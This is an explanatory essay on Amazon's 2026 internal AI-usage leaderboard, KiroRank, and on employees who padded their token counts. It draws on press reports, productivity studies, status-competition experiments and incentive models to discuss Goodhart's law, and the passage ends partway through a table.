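# Amazon's AI-usage leaderboard and Goodhart's law

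## The Amazon leaderboard, from its launch to its shutdown

In the spring of 2026, some Amazon employees had AI programs do unnecessary work to climb internal rankings of AI use. A group of employees created one of these rankings, KiroRank, which went offline in the last week of May. A senior vice-president told staff that the ranking had increased the company's costs. Nearly everything publicly known about the episode comes from press reports, most of which rely on anonymous sources.

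According to most accounts, the rankings were based on token counts. A token is a unit of text, often a word or part of one, that companies use to measure and bill for an AI model's input and output. An AI agent is a program in which an AI model takes many steps by itself, using tools such as a code editor or email. Kiro is Amazon's AI coding tool, on the market since July 2025. MeshClaw is an internal tool that Amazon employees can use to create agents that sort email, start code deployments and work in apps such as Slack. Some employees used it to increase their token counts.

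A token count is a proxy, something people measure because what they care about (here, useful work done with AI) is hard to measure. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value once it becomes a target, which gives people a reason to raise it for its own sake. Lichtenberg (2026) applied the law to KiroRank in the Fortune article *‘We may be flying blind’*, less than two weeks after news of the shutdown broke.

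### The order of events

No report gives a launch date for KiroRank. Amazon's spokesperson called it "recently created" when the shutdown became news.

*An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times report of February 20 that was mainly about outages, also described Amazon's push to use AI. Employees said the company had a target for 80 percent of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and was tracking adoption closely. Token counts appeared on internal leaderboards in the same months. The newspaper later dated that change only to "earlier this year", so early 2026 is the most precise date available.

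MeshClaw seems to have arrived after Amazon began counting employees' AI use. Amazon modeled it on OpenClaw, a program for running agents on one's own computer that became a sensation in February. More than three dozen employees worked on MeshClaw, and the company began deploying it widely only a few weeks before mid-May.

The gaming (raising the measure in ways that do not serve its purpose) became public on Tuesday, May 12, when the Financial Times published *Amazon staff use AI tool for unnecessary tasks to inflate usage scores*. Fortune (2026) picked up the story the same day. Employees told the Financial Times that colleagues were using MeshClaw to automate unnecessary activity so that their token consumption would rise. The employees attributed this to pressure to adopt the technology. In 2026 slang the practice is called "tokenmaxxing", a word that also covers boasting about heavy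 use. "Padding" is narrower and means using AI only to raise a usage count.

By that date Amazon had already restricted access to some of the figures. It used to post team-wide statistics on AI use, but had "recently" limited access so that only the employee and managers could see an employee's numbers. The May 12 article itself reported the restriction, so the change came before any bad press the article caused. It is unclear whether the reporter's questions prompted it.

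The Financial Times reported the end of KiroRank on Thursday, May 28, according to a listing of the headline in ScienceToStartup's *Amazon has shut down an internal leaderboard* (2026). In the closest retelling of the report, Human Resources Director's *Amazon shuts down AI leaderboard after 'tokenmaxxing'*, two people familiar with the matter said that workers had learned that week that the service was off. Lichtenberg dates the shutdown to May 29, which cannot be right if the newspaper reported it a day earlier. Amazon most likely notified staff between Monday, May 25, and that Thursday.

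Dave Treadwell, an Amazon senior vice-president, spoke to employees in the same week. According to people who heard him, he said that the ranking's makers had "good intentions", but that workers had padded their token consumption and the company had paid for it. "Please don't use AI just for the sake of using AI," he told them. Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI* gives a longer version, in which he asked them to use it to solve customer and business problems and to innovate. He also wanted them to stop concentrating on usage and build better products.

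Within days, 404 Media, a technology news site, published a separate account from Amazon employees, some of whom admitted to cheating. The full article is for subscribers, but Mediaweek's *Amazon scraps AI leaderboard after workers caught cheating* (2026) summarized it at length on June 3, and Tech Newsday's *Amazon shuts down internal AI leaderboard* (2026) followed a day later with more quotations from the employees. Amazon revised its guideline for software engineers that autumn, as Tilo reported on October 27 in *Amazon admits AI metrics are flawed but says they still count* (2026).

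### A target, a set of statistics and a ranking

The first reports on Amazon's "AI leaderboard" describe a target for weekly AI use, a set of token statistics and a ranking built by employees. These differed in who ran them and in what employees could gain by inflating their usage. Much of the coverage treats them as a single scheme with an 80 percent quota.

The 80 percent target was for the share of developers who used AI at all in a given week. A developer who asked Kiro one question counted as much as one who left agents running every night, so the target gave no one a reason to use more than a few tokens. Reports worded the target differently. In February, employees spoke of 80 percent of developers using AI "for coding tasks"; by May the figure was "more than 80 per cent", with no mention of coding. Employees were the source for the first report and apparently for the second, and Amazon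 neither confirmed nor denied the number in either article. Later writers dropped the attribution, and People Matters' *Amazon's AI push backfires after employees drive up costs* describes the targets as a requirement.

The token statistics were Amazon's own. The company told Fortune that it measures token use to understand cost and efficiency, and that it discourages using such figures to judge developers' productivity. It had also told employees that the statistics would play no part in performance evaluations, but several of them believed that managers were looking at them anyway.

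KiroRank ranked individual employees by their use of Kiro. It was linked to PhoneTool, Amazon's internal staff directory, where employees could earn badge-like awards that appear beside their names. So a high rank brought a reward that colleagues could see, though no report mentions money or promotion as a prize. Amazon told Fortune that the ranking was in beta and that only some employees used it.

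KiroRank and the statistics that Amazon restricted before May 12 were probably separate systems. Employees told 404 Media that the KiroRank dashboard was open to people throughout the company, whereas only an employee and a manager could see the restricted statistics. Amazon's spokesperson also called KiroRank "one of the internal dashboards", and the Financial Times did not mention it in its first article, about token leaderboards and MeshClaw. The padding that the newspaper described in mid-May may have been aimed at KiroRank, another board, or a manager's private view of the numbers.

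It is also unclear exactly what KiroRank counted. *Amazon Shuts Down AI Leaderboard After Employee ‘Tokenmaxxing’* (2026), which carries Business Insider's reporting, says it tracked token use. Human Resources Director, following the Financial Times, describes a score for "activity" on Kiro. These may well be the same measure, since activity on an AI tool consumes tokens, but nobody has published the formula. It is unclear, too, whether work done through MeshClaw counted toward a ranking of Kiro use. heise online's *Too much tokenmaxxing?* reports that staff probably used both tools to generate activity, but it doesn't connect MeshClaw to the score.

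### What Amazon said about compulsion

An Amazon spokesperson told 404 Media that KiroRank "was not a formal or approved tool" and that its creators never meant to promote AI use for its own sake. The company also said it does not mandate the use of AI tools.

News outlets reported that second statement differently. Mediaweek wrote that Amazon does not require teams to use AI tools "or track their usage". Tech Newsday wrote that Amazon denied tracking employees' usage "as a performance metric". Business Insider reported that teams are free to decide both how they use the tools and how they track that use. Mediaweek's wording could suggest that Amazon does no tracking, but the company itself says it measures tokens. Business Insider's version fits the other facts best, with headquarters allowing teams to track AI use but not ordering them to.

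A company can, strictly speaking, have an 80 percent target without a mandate. The target applies to the share of developers who use a tool, so a fifth of them could abstain and the company would still meet it. But managers have to raise that share. One employee told 404 Media that they cheated on the ranking after hearing in a performance review that they were not using AI enough. If that account is accurate, at least one manager was treating AI use as an obligation, whatever the policy was. It is only one account, and it is hard to know how typical that review was.

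### Why the ranking ended

Staff heard two reasons for the shutdown in the same week. According to the internal notice, the dashboard and the PhoneTool awards were meant to "create awareness" of how AI could speed up development work, and the project could end because enough people now knew the tools to meet that goal. Treadwell said that people had padded their use and Amazon had paid for it.

Employees who talked to 404 Media did not believe the notice. They suspected that Amazon closed the leaderboard because it was easy to cheat and encouraged wasteful, expensive use. One of them repeated the official reasoning, then said "my theory" was that management wanted to stop rewarding overconsumption.

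These explanations could all be true. If nearly every developer already used Kiro, a ranking meant to spread awareness was no longer of much use, and a modest amount of padding would be enough to make it not worth keeping. But the explanations are not equally well supported. The claim that the project had succeeded is the hardest to check, because no report of the notice includes an adoption figure or a threshold for ending the project. The claim also came at a convenient time, about two weeks after the first article on padding.

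Treadwell's explanation deserves more weight. He is the only person involved who is both senior and named, and an executive has little to gain from telling staff that an internal ranking wasted the company's money. However, his words reached the press through people in the audience, and no one has reported him giving a figure for the waste. The employees' suspicion agrees with his account but adds limited support, because they used the ranking and were guessing at a decision others had made.

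Publicity may also have contributed to the shutdown, although nobody at Amazon has said so. Heise online writes that Meta reportedly stopped a similar employee-made leaderboard, "Claudeonomics", in April after press coverage. Amazon's ranking also closed after articles about it appeared. Two cases are limited evidence, though, and KiroRank's cost alone would have been reason enough to close it.

The closing announcement, which said KiroRank had reached its goals, is hard to reconcile with Amazon's description of it as an unapproved tool. So is the project's ability to put badges in the company directory. Still, a few engineers may have run it on the side. The group that built the ranking may have written the notice, and Amazon may let employees set up directory badges without approval. 404 Media calls the notice Amazon's official announcement, but no account names its author. At most, the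 evidence supports the conclusion that management knew of the ranking by the end of May and had let it run until then. One worker said that many of the comments under the announcement asked for the ranking back.

### How solid the record is

The evidence that some employees padded their AI use is about as strong as anonymous reporting can provide. The Financial Times' first article was weaker evidence than its many retellings suggest, because the employees in it were describing what colleagues did. 404 Media then found people who said they had cheated. Treadwell's remarks, which came from management, also support the claim. Amazon disputed what KiroRank was for but has not been reported as denying that people gamed it.

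It is unknown how many employees padded their activity. Amazon spokesperson Montana MacLachlan told The Guardian that the company has hundreds of thousands of corporate employees, and the reports quote only a handful of people on padding. Because these people chose to talk to a journalist, they may be more critical of the company than their colleagues, or more active on the ranking. Amazon has not published how many people used KiroRank or how many of them padded. 404 Media withheld the exact methods to protect its sources, so outsiders cannot use them to estimate how much activity one person could have produced.

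The cost of the padding is also unknown. Treadwell said there was one, but no figure has followed. Many articles about the leaderboard mention Amazon's expected capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026, most of it for AI and data centers. That money is for building infrastructure, so it doesn't show what the padding cost, which could have been negligible or substantial.

Some of the later coverage is unreliable. People Matters presents the affair as Amazon's own attempt to encourage AI use, although employees built the ranking. It also attributes the word "tokenmaxxing" to Treadwell, which other accounts of his remarks do not. Maruccia's TechSpot article, *Amazon employees are inflating AI usage to top leaderboards and impress managers*, says the company was "actively encouraging" staff to inflate their numbers, whereas the Financial Times had reported pressure to use the tools. The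 article also attributes the claim of inflated figures to three employees, but the newspaper had cited three people on the rollout of MeshClaw and an unstated number on the inflated figures. It also says Amazon restricted the statistics to "internal staff only", although the dashboard was already internal.

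## What a token count measures and how it can be run up

A token count is a running total over calls to a model. In each call, an AI tool sends the model text, the model produces more text, and the provider counts the tokens in both. *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) uses a typical definition, which adds up input and output tokens over every call, including calls by any helper agents that the main agent starts.

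The user types very little of the input. Most of it is standing instructions, files the agent has opened, results of commands it has run, and the conversation so far. The output is the answer, any code, and often reasoning that the user never sees. OpenAI and Anthropic charge for this hidden reasoning like any other output, according to *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (2026).

A token count measures how much text models processed on someone's behalf. The total is the same whether a developer ships the resulting code, deletes it or never looks at it. Treating it as a measure of useful work assumes that people ask only for things they need and that equally valuable things take similar amounts of text. People who pad their counts with unneeded requests violate the first assumption, and the second was doubtful even before anyone did that. In October 2026, Amazon itself told engineers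 that using more tokens is not the same as delivering more value, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon tells engineers to stop 'tokenmaxxing' to look productive*.

### How fifty steps add up to three million tokens

A language model keeps no memory between calls, so an agent usually sends it the entire history again at each new step, with the latest result added at the end. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe this arrangement in OpenHands, the coding agent they tested in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*

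Suppose an agent starts with 10,000 tokens of instructions and files, and each step adds 2,000 more. The first call has 10,000 input tokens, the second 12,000 and the fiftieth 108,000. The total input is:

50 × 10,000 + 2,000 × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + 49) = 500,000 + 2,450,000 = 2,950,000 tokens

A short question in a chat window might use 1,000 tokens. Someone who asked twenty such questions every working day would take about seven months to use as many tokens as this run.

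The total also grows faster than the number of steps, because the model processes all the earlier steps again at each new one. A run of 100 steps would use 10.9 million input tokens, nearly four times as many as a run of 50. Some tools slow this growth by replacing the full history with a short record of each step.

Real measurements are of a similar order. Bai and colleagues found that coding tasks done by agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as conversations about code. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) reports that at JetBrains, which makes programming tools, the median call sent the model about 400 times as many tokens as it got back.

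Providers charge less for repeated text through caching, which means storing the work of processing a piece of text and reusing it when the same text comes back. In the example above, only 108,000 of the 2.95 million input tokens are new, and the other 96 percent are repeats. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of agents that repair software bugs, reports that cached text also made up 96 percent of the input of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. If repeats cost a tenth of the normal price, caching would cut the input bill in the example by about 87 percent, leaving aside any fee for storing the text, but a ranking that counted all input would still show 2.95 million tokens.

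A ranking could also leave out cached tokens, or count only output, as *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* does. An agent's rereading would then add little to an employee's score, although the employee could still raise it by asking for long, useless documents. KiroRank's formula is unpublished, so it is unclear how much rereading added to scores there.

Some Amazon staff padded their token counts by giving agents unnecessary tasks, which is consistent with this arithmetic, but the details of those tasks are not public. Some blogs describe detailed methods without giving a source, so they are not evidence of what Amazon's employees did. Agents would make padding easy, since one instruction can set off dozens of steps while the employee does something else.

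### The same count for different work

Imagine three employees whose agents each use three million tokens in an afternoon. One agent fixes a bug that had stumped a team for weeks, another keeps retrying a repair that fails, and the third writes a report that nobody needs. A token ranking gives all three employees the same credit.

Agents often get stuck. Bai and colleagues had eight models, all from 2025, attempt 500 real software problems four times each. On average, the longest attempt at a problem used about twice as many tokens as the shortest, and in extreme cases it used 30 times as many. Accuracy tended to peak at a moderate token count and then level off. In the attempts that used the most tokens, agents more often returned to files they had already read or edited. The models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that all of them failed than on the 230 that all of them solved,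 so a ranking by tokens would have tended to put failures above successes.

A high count doesn't reliably indicate a hard task either. Of the problems that experts expected to take a programmer under 15 minutes, 6.7 percent used more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The choice of model also mattered. On the same problems, Claude Sonnet 4.5 used on average over 1.5 million more tokens than GPT-5. Newer models may waste fewer tokens, but the count still depends on the model. At JetBrains in the summer of 2026, token use was about 45 percent higher in weeks on a newly released model, for the same amount of saved code changes.

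A skilled developer can lower the token count. *Tokalator* (2026), which presents a toolkit for trimming what coding assistants read, describes a developer with 23 files open and 85,200 tokens being sent to the model. Twelve barely relevant configuration files accounted for 18,000 of those tokens. Trimming reduced the total to 67,200, and the same reduction at every step of a 50-step run would save 900,000 tokens.

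That is one case reported by the toolkit's own makers, and trimming can backfire. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing 38.4 percent of the tokens from tool results raised the bill by 6.8 percent, because the agent took extra turns to recover what was missing. But a developer who describes a task precisely, closes irrelevant files and stops a failing run early will usually need fewer tokens for the same result, and would therefore rank below a careless colleague on a token leaderboard.

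### Randomized trials of AI coding tools

A usage count might still be a rough guide to output if people who use AI more also get more done. The best test would randomly assign some developers to use more AI than others. The main trials so far have compared working with AI to working without it, so they show whether the tools help but not whether heavy use helps more than moderate use.

The largest result comes from *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, by Cui, Demirer and colleagues. The paper combines three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. A random subset of the developers received an early tool that suggested code as they typed but did not act as an agent. Completed tasks rose by 26 percent, with a standard error of about 10 points, so the data are compatible with a gain of anywhere from 6 to 46 percent.

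For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had sixteen experienced developers do 246 tasks in projects they knew well. The researchers randomly decided for each task whether the developers could use AI. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them 20 percent faster. The slowdown applies to the tools of early 2025, but the gap between the developers' estimates and the measured times is still a reason to be careful with surveys in which developers report large time savings.

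METR (2026) then ran a second experiment with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time for the ten developers returning from the first trial and 4 percent less for the 47 new ones. Both estimates are consistent with no effect. METR considers the data unreliable because 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they held back some tasks that they did not want to do without AI. The estimates therefore probably understate the benefit, and METR thinks that developers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

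### What company data show about heavier use

The JetBrains study provides the closest evidence on tokens themselves. Agarwal and colleagues matched the token logs of 404 engineers to their commits (saved sets of code changes) over five weeks in June, July and early August 2026. The company had set no target for token use.

Engineers made about 10 percent more commits in weeks when they used twice as many tokens, with a plausible range of 2 to 25 percent. For someone who normally makes eight commits a week, that is less than one extra. The researchers also sorted the weeks into five groups by number of commits. Within each group, a week at the 90th percentile for token use had 39 to 240 times as many tokens as a week at the 10th. Even without a competition, an engineer's token count was a poor guide to how much code they had committed.

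Commits are themselves a crude proxy, which could be part of the problem. When the researchers used the number of changed lines to correct for noise in the commit counts, the link became stronger but remained far from proportional. They also estimate that up to two fifths of token use did not vary with commits at all, and they cannot say how much of that was waste. In a separate survey, technical staff reported using coding agents for something besides coding, such as research or planning, in 89 percent of their evaluations. Some of the missing output was therefore probably real work that leaves no commit. But respondents also named wrong or poor-quality output as the most common way they lost time to the tools. JetBrains employs some of the researchers and sells AI coding tools, though that would give it more reason to want a strong link than a weak one.

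Two studies from Microsoft, which also sells such tools, found larger gains. They counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes that a developer submits for review before they join the main code. *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* (Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill, 2026) followed 16,223 engineers over 43 weeks of 2025 and compared each engineer's weeks with one another, holding coding and browsing time constant. Engineers completed 21 percent more pull requests in weeks of light use than in weeks without the tool, 39 percent more in moderate weeks and 41 percent more in heavy weeks, which began at 165 interactions. Almost all of the gain therefore came below that level. If this pattern is causal and carries over to newer tools, a leaderboard pushes its most competitive users into the range where more use adds the least.

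Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, found no such flattening. Engineers who took up these newer agents in early 2026 merged about 24 percent more pull requests than the researchers' model predicted they would have without them. Engineers merged 15 percent more in weeks with three days of use than in their own weeks of no use, and 50 percent more in weeks with five or more. The study counted days of use, not tokens, and this weekly comparison did not hold working time constant. The researchers treat the rise as an association, and part of it is probably explained by the fact that someone who uses an agent on five days has also worked on at least five days.

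*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a mid-sized software firm whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had reached 2.09 times their earlier level. Over the last nine months of that period, they rose about 1.7-fold, while monthly spending on Claude Code tokens rose roughly 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer. Some of the increase in spending probably reflects a move from Cursor, an older tool whose cost is not in the figures.

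This firm had a target for output and no limit on developers' token use. He and colleagues found little sign that people met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines. But the share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent.

More code does not always mean more software that people use. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a code-hosting site. They estimate that adopting all three generations of AI coding tools raised commits (saved code changes) by 180 percent but releases (finished, published versions) by only 30 percent. Across four app marketplaces, they found more new apps but no increase in total use. They attribute this to a bottleneck, since people still have to review and release what the tools write. These figures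 could miss quality improvements that don't show up in releases or usage, and software that companies build for themselves.

Engineering analytics vendors report a similar pattern, although they only partly disclose their methods. According to Agarwal and colleagues' summary of data from one vendor, Jellyfish, the heaviest tenth of users merged nearly three times as many pull requests a week as the lightest tenth, at about 300 times the token cost per pull request. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, reports that in another vendor's data on 22,000 developers, from Faros AI, individual gains persisted, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request grew several times faster. These vendors sell more elaborate measurements, so they benefit when simple token counts look inadequate.

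### Uber's experience

Uber encouraged heavy AI use with its own leaderboard, then struggled to show what it had gained. Angelo (2026), in *Uber burned through its entire 2026 AI budget in four months*, reports that the leaderboard ranked teams by total use of AI tools, and that the company spent its whole 2026 budget for AI coding tools in four months. In May, Andrew Macdonald, Uber's president and chief operating officer, said of the connection between rising use of Claude Code and useful new features for customers, "That link is not there yet." He said the company might be shipping more, but that it was very hard to conclude from usage statistics that it was producing, say, 25 percent more useful features.

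Macdonald was giving an executive's judgment, and he did not say the tools had no benefit. His remark is still informative because Uber had a strong reason to look for a return on money it had already spent.

By August, Uber's chief technology officer, Praveen Neppalli Naga, was reporting that the company's cost per token had fallen and that four times as many employees were using the most advanced AI tools (Rogelberg, 2026, *After blowing through its entire 2026 AI budget in months*). Uber had improved its caching, changed the default model and shown engineers what their use cost. Naga did not say whether the company was using more or less computing than earlier in the year.

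## Why staff chased a score that officially did not count

Amazon had promised that token statistics would not count in performance evaluations, yet some employees ran up their numbers anyway. Those who spoke to journalists said either that they suspected a low number could hurt their careers or that they and their colleagues wanted to win.

### What employees believed about their managers

PYMNTS's *Amazon Workers Say Pressure Leads to Needless AI Use* quotes an employee who told the Financial Times, "Managers are looking at it." The same person said that tracking created perverse incentives and that some people were "very competitive about it." Roytburg (2026), in *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’*, reports that another employee spoke of "so much pressure" to use the tools.

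Amazon's own changes did little to settle the matter. When the company restricted the statistics, it removed colleagues from the audience but kept the manager, who is the person with most influence over a review. An employee also has no way to check a promise that the figures won't count, because a low number can color a manager's opinion without ever appearing in the written evaluation. Human Resources Director's *Amazon workers are gaming the AI leaderboard. HR built it* makes a similar argument, that people respond to what they think management is watching and not to what the policy documents say. (The claim in its headline is unsupported, since a group of employees built KiroRank.)

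The most direct evidence linking evaluation to gaming comes from an employee who cheated after a critical performance review. The employee described automating prompts to produce large amounts of AI activity unrelated to the job. Tech Newsday reports that the employee also called maximizing the output "the most fun I've had at work", so fear was not the only motive.

404 Media later wrote, in *Salesforce's internal AI leaderboard has teams competing for little trophies*, that Amazon employees had cheated "sometimes to score better on performance reviews". That wording suggests several cases, but the published accounts of the original reporting describe only one. Roytburg suggested in May that usage might not have earned anyone at Amazon much more than "brownie points".

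Amazon's annual review process, called Forte, helps the company set future pay. Fortune's *Amazon demands proof of productivity from employees* (2026) reports that the latest version puts more weight on individual accomplishments, which the guidelines define as projects, goals or improvements that show the impact of someone's work. A large token count doesn't fit that definition. Engineers described a similar pressure in 2025, when they told the New York Times that AI was technically optional but had become necessary to meet output goals that affected their reviews, according to TechSpot's *Amazon engineers say AI has turned coding into an assembly line*. Both pressures are good reasons to use AI for real work, but neither explains padding, which produces no accomplishments and meets no output goal. Padding could help an employee's career only if someone looks at the usage figure itself.

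### Clarity, reviews and promotions

On February 19, 2026, Catherine Perloff reported in The Information that Amazon used an internal system called Clarity to track how often employees used AI tools. She cited two people with knowledge of the tracking, who said Clarity also recorded office attendance. According to a forum repost of her article, *Amazon Tracking Employee Usage of AI*, the system showed overall AI use by team, and at least some managers could see which tools people were using, including Kiro.

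The article also describes Amazon as one of several companies that track AI use and treat it as a factor in pay and promotions. Its evidence on promotions comes from one unit, Supply Chain Optimization Technologies, or SCOT, which helps manage costs in Amazon's retail and logistics business. In a memo that apparently dates from July 2025, SCOT's vice president, Matt Taddy, announced that assessments of everyone up for promotion would include questions about AI. Previously, only candidates for promotions above a middle-management level had faced such questions. One question asks for specific examples, with measurable outcomes, of how the candidate used AI to innovate, improve customers' experience or work more efficiently.

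Those questions are about results, and a candidate could not answer them with a token total. The article does not indicate that Clarity's data was used in the assessments. Later coverage treated the tracker and the questions as one system. Asia Business Daily's *Amazon Encourages Use of In-house AI Tool 'Kiro'*, which relied on news agencies, reported that Amazon tracked employees' AI use and used it in personnel evaluations.

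There is reasonably good evidence for the tracking and for the promotion questions in one unit, but the claim that Clarity's numbers fed into reviews is unproven. Amazon's reply to The Information doesn't rule it out. A spokesperson said the company focused on AI adoption and sharing best practices, "whether that's during a review process or throughout the year," which nearly confirms that AI adoption comes up in reviews. It is also unclear whether Clarity supplied the token statistics that Amazon promised not to use in evaluations.

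Employees could also see other companies making AI use count. According to the same article, Meta told staff in January that it would consider metrics including the use of AI to generate code when deciding reviews and bonuses, and Accenture said that promotion to senior levels would require "regular adoption" of AI. An Amazon engineer who read this news might reasonably have doubted that Amazon would ignore its own AI-usage figures for long.

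A memo that Amazon published in October 2026 suggests that the doubt was sensible. In the memo, *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, Terkowitz (2026) calls token use and similar metrics "deeply flawed". But Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing* that the memo also describes them as appropriate, if used with care, when engineers think about their careers. The memo advises managers to find out why those in the bottom tenth for AI adoption use AI so little. Osmonbekov takes this to mean individuals, whereas Tilo takes it to mean teams. Tilo also notes that the memo does not say whether the metrics enter formal reviews or promotion decisions. The memo came five months after KiroRank closed, so it can't have caused the padding, but it shows that the company never fully separated usage figures from careers.

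Fear of layoffs plausibly encouraged padding, but this is a guess, because none of the employees quoted on padding mentioned them. Amazon eliminated 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January 2026. The chief executive, Andy Jassy, said that the cuts were about the company's culture and not about AI, but managers seeking promotion were asked in the SCOT memo for examples of using AI to deliver results while "reducing or not growing headcount". Padding took an employee a few minutes, while a bad review could mean losing a raise or, in a year of layoffs, perhaps a job. Even a small chance that a manager was looking at the scores would therefore make padding seem worthwhile.

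### Rank as its own reward

Fear of managers is only part of the explanation. KiroRank also gave staff a visible rank and badges in the staff directory. People will work for such rewards, and cheat for them, even when they know that no money or promotion will follow.

The best evidence for this is a laboratory experiment reported in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status* (Charness, Masclet and Villeval, 2014). The researchers gave 585 students in Rennes and Lyon a dull task, decoding numbers into letters, in ten rounds of up to two minutes. Each round paid a flat one euro, however much the student did. Students could stop at any time and read magazines instead. A computer put them into new groups of three for every round.

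Some groups got no information about how others had done. In other groups, each student saw all three scores at the end of the round. This raised average output by about 25 percent, from 23.15 to 28.84 correct answers. Students did no work in 7.8 percent of cases when they were not shown the others' scores and in 0.6 percent when they were.

Charness and colleagues then let some students change the scores. In one version, a student could buy up to 20 extra points for five cents each, taken from their own wage. In another, a student could pay the same price to remove points anonymously from a group member.

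In a typical round, about 15 percent of students bought points for themselves, and 35 percent did so at least once in the ten rounds. Those who bought points spent an average of 28 percent of that round's wage. Sabotage was less common, at about 7 percent in a typical round, but about 35 percent also tried it at least once. None of them could earn anything by it. Group members could see that a score had been topped up, but students in later rounds saw only how often someone had finished first or last, so they couldn't tell whether a first place had been bought.

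Students bought more points when they were tied or in second or third place. Better performers also bought more, after the researchers controlled for rank. Cheating was therefore not mainly a substitute for work. Likewise, the Amazon staff who padded their scores may have included some of the company's most enthusiastic AI users.

The researchers also tested symbols similar to KiroRank's badges, giving the winner in some groups a picture of a gold medal and the loser a donkey hat. These symbols slightly lowered output and roughly doubled the share of students who committed sabotage in a typical round, to about 14 percent. They made no clear difference to how many points students bought for themselves. Badges may therefore encourage padding less than the ranking itself does.

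The ranking still helped when students could buy points. They decoded 28.14 items on average, not significantly fewer than in the groups where no one could cheat. Sabotage did more damage, reducing real output to 25.51 items and final scores to 25.09. No one has reported sabotage at Amazon, where lowering a colleague's token count would be difficult.

An experiment with students and small sums cannot show how many Amazon employees padded their scores. The button for buying points may have suggested to the students that they should use it, and they faced no punishment, whereas an employee might worry about getting caught. On the other hand, the students paid for extra points out of their own wages, while Amazon's employees did not pay for their tokens.

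Rankings do not always motivate people. Charness and colleagues cite a field experiment by Barankay in which telling salespeople their rank reduced their effort, apparently because it demoralized those who ranked lower than they expected. At Salesforce, teams compete for trophies on an AI leaderboard. An employee told 404 Media that people pay attention to it, yet use of the company's own AI agent product had fallen by as much as 65 percent on some teams.

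A ranking also differs from an ordinary usage target because one person can rise only if another falls. Each employee who pads their usage pushes honest colleagues down and gives them a reason to raise their own scores. In the experiment, students who ranked lower in one round worked harder in the next. If everyone on a token leaderboard doubled their padding, the order would stay the same, but the company would pay for twice as much padding.

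### Rewarding the part of a job that is easy to measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain why rewarding one part of a job can make overall performance worse. Most jobs include some tasks that are hard to measure. Rewarding the measurable tasks makes people work harder, but it also makes them shift time and attention away from the rest. In one of their examples, a factory worker paid per unit has a reason to produce more units at the expense of quality, or to neglect the machines.

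Suppose that an employer can measure and reward only one of two tasks. The worker does some of the other task without a reward, out of interest or a sense of duty. If the worker doesn't mind risk, the best reward per unit of the measured task is:

reward = B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ / C₂₂)

B₁ and B₂ are how much the employer gains from a little more of the measured task and the unmeasured task, respectively. C₁₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of the measured one, and C₂₂ is how much harder the unmeasured task becomes as the worker does more of it. C₁₂ / C₂₂ is therefore the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work.

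Suppose a unit of the measured task is worth 2 and a unit of the unmeasured task is worth 3. If an extra unit of measured work displaces half a unit of the other, the best reward is 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, compared with 2 if the tasks did not compete. If it displaces a full unit, the best reward is 2 − 3 = −1, so the employer should discourage the measured task. If the tasks help each other, the amount displaced is negative and the best reward is higher than 2.

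Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more extreme result. Suppose that both tasks draw on the same pool of effort, that the worker has no preference between them, and that the job is worthless without the unmeasured one. On a fixed wage, the worker will put in a comfortable amount of effort and divide it as the employer asks. But any reward for the measured task, however small, makes that task more attractive than the other. The worker then moves all their effort to it and the job becomes worthless, so the employer does best to offer no reward for the measured task.

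Real engineers are not indifferent in this way, since many care about the quality of their work and would not abandon it for a badge. But the effect on AI use is still in the same direction. Engineers get no credit in a token count for checking the model's output or recognizing when a task is quicker without AI, so those who compete on tokens have a reason to do less of both.

This only partly explains padding, though, because agents run in the background and padding may take little time away from anything else. The main loss is then the computing bill. Holmstrom and Milgrom briefly note that workers may be able to manipulate the measure, for instance by altering accounting figures, and that an employer must then weigh the resources wasted on manipulation against the real work that the reward encourages.

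### A simple model of padding

An illustrative model shows how that balance can tip. Its numbers are chosen to make the arithmetic easy and are not estimates for Amazon.

An employee chooses an amount of useful AI use, u, and an amount of padding, p. A ranking counts both, so the score is u + p. The employee gets a personal benefit of a for each unit of useful use, because it helps with the job, and b for each unit of score. The effort costs u²/2 for useful use and p²/(2k) for padding, where a larger k means that padding is easier. The employee therefore maximizes:

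a·u + b·(u + p) − u²/2 − p²/(2k)

One more unit of useful use brings a + b and takes u in effort, so the employee stops at u = a + b. One more unit of padding brings b and takes p/k in effort, so the employee stops at p = kb. Without a ranking, b is zero, so nobody pads.

Let the company gain 3 from each unit of useful use and pay 0.5 in computing for each unit of either kind. Its net gain is 3u − 0.5(u + p). With a = 1, the results are:

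| Situation | Useful use | Padding | Score | Company's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ranking (b = 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Ranking (b = 1), padding laborious (k = 0.1) | 2 | 0.1 | 2.1 | 4.95 |
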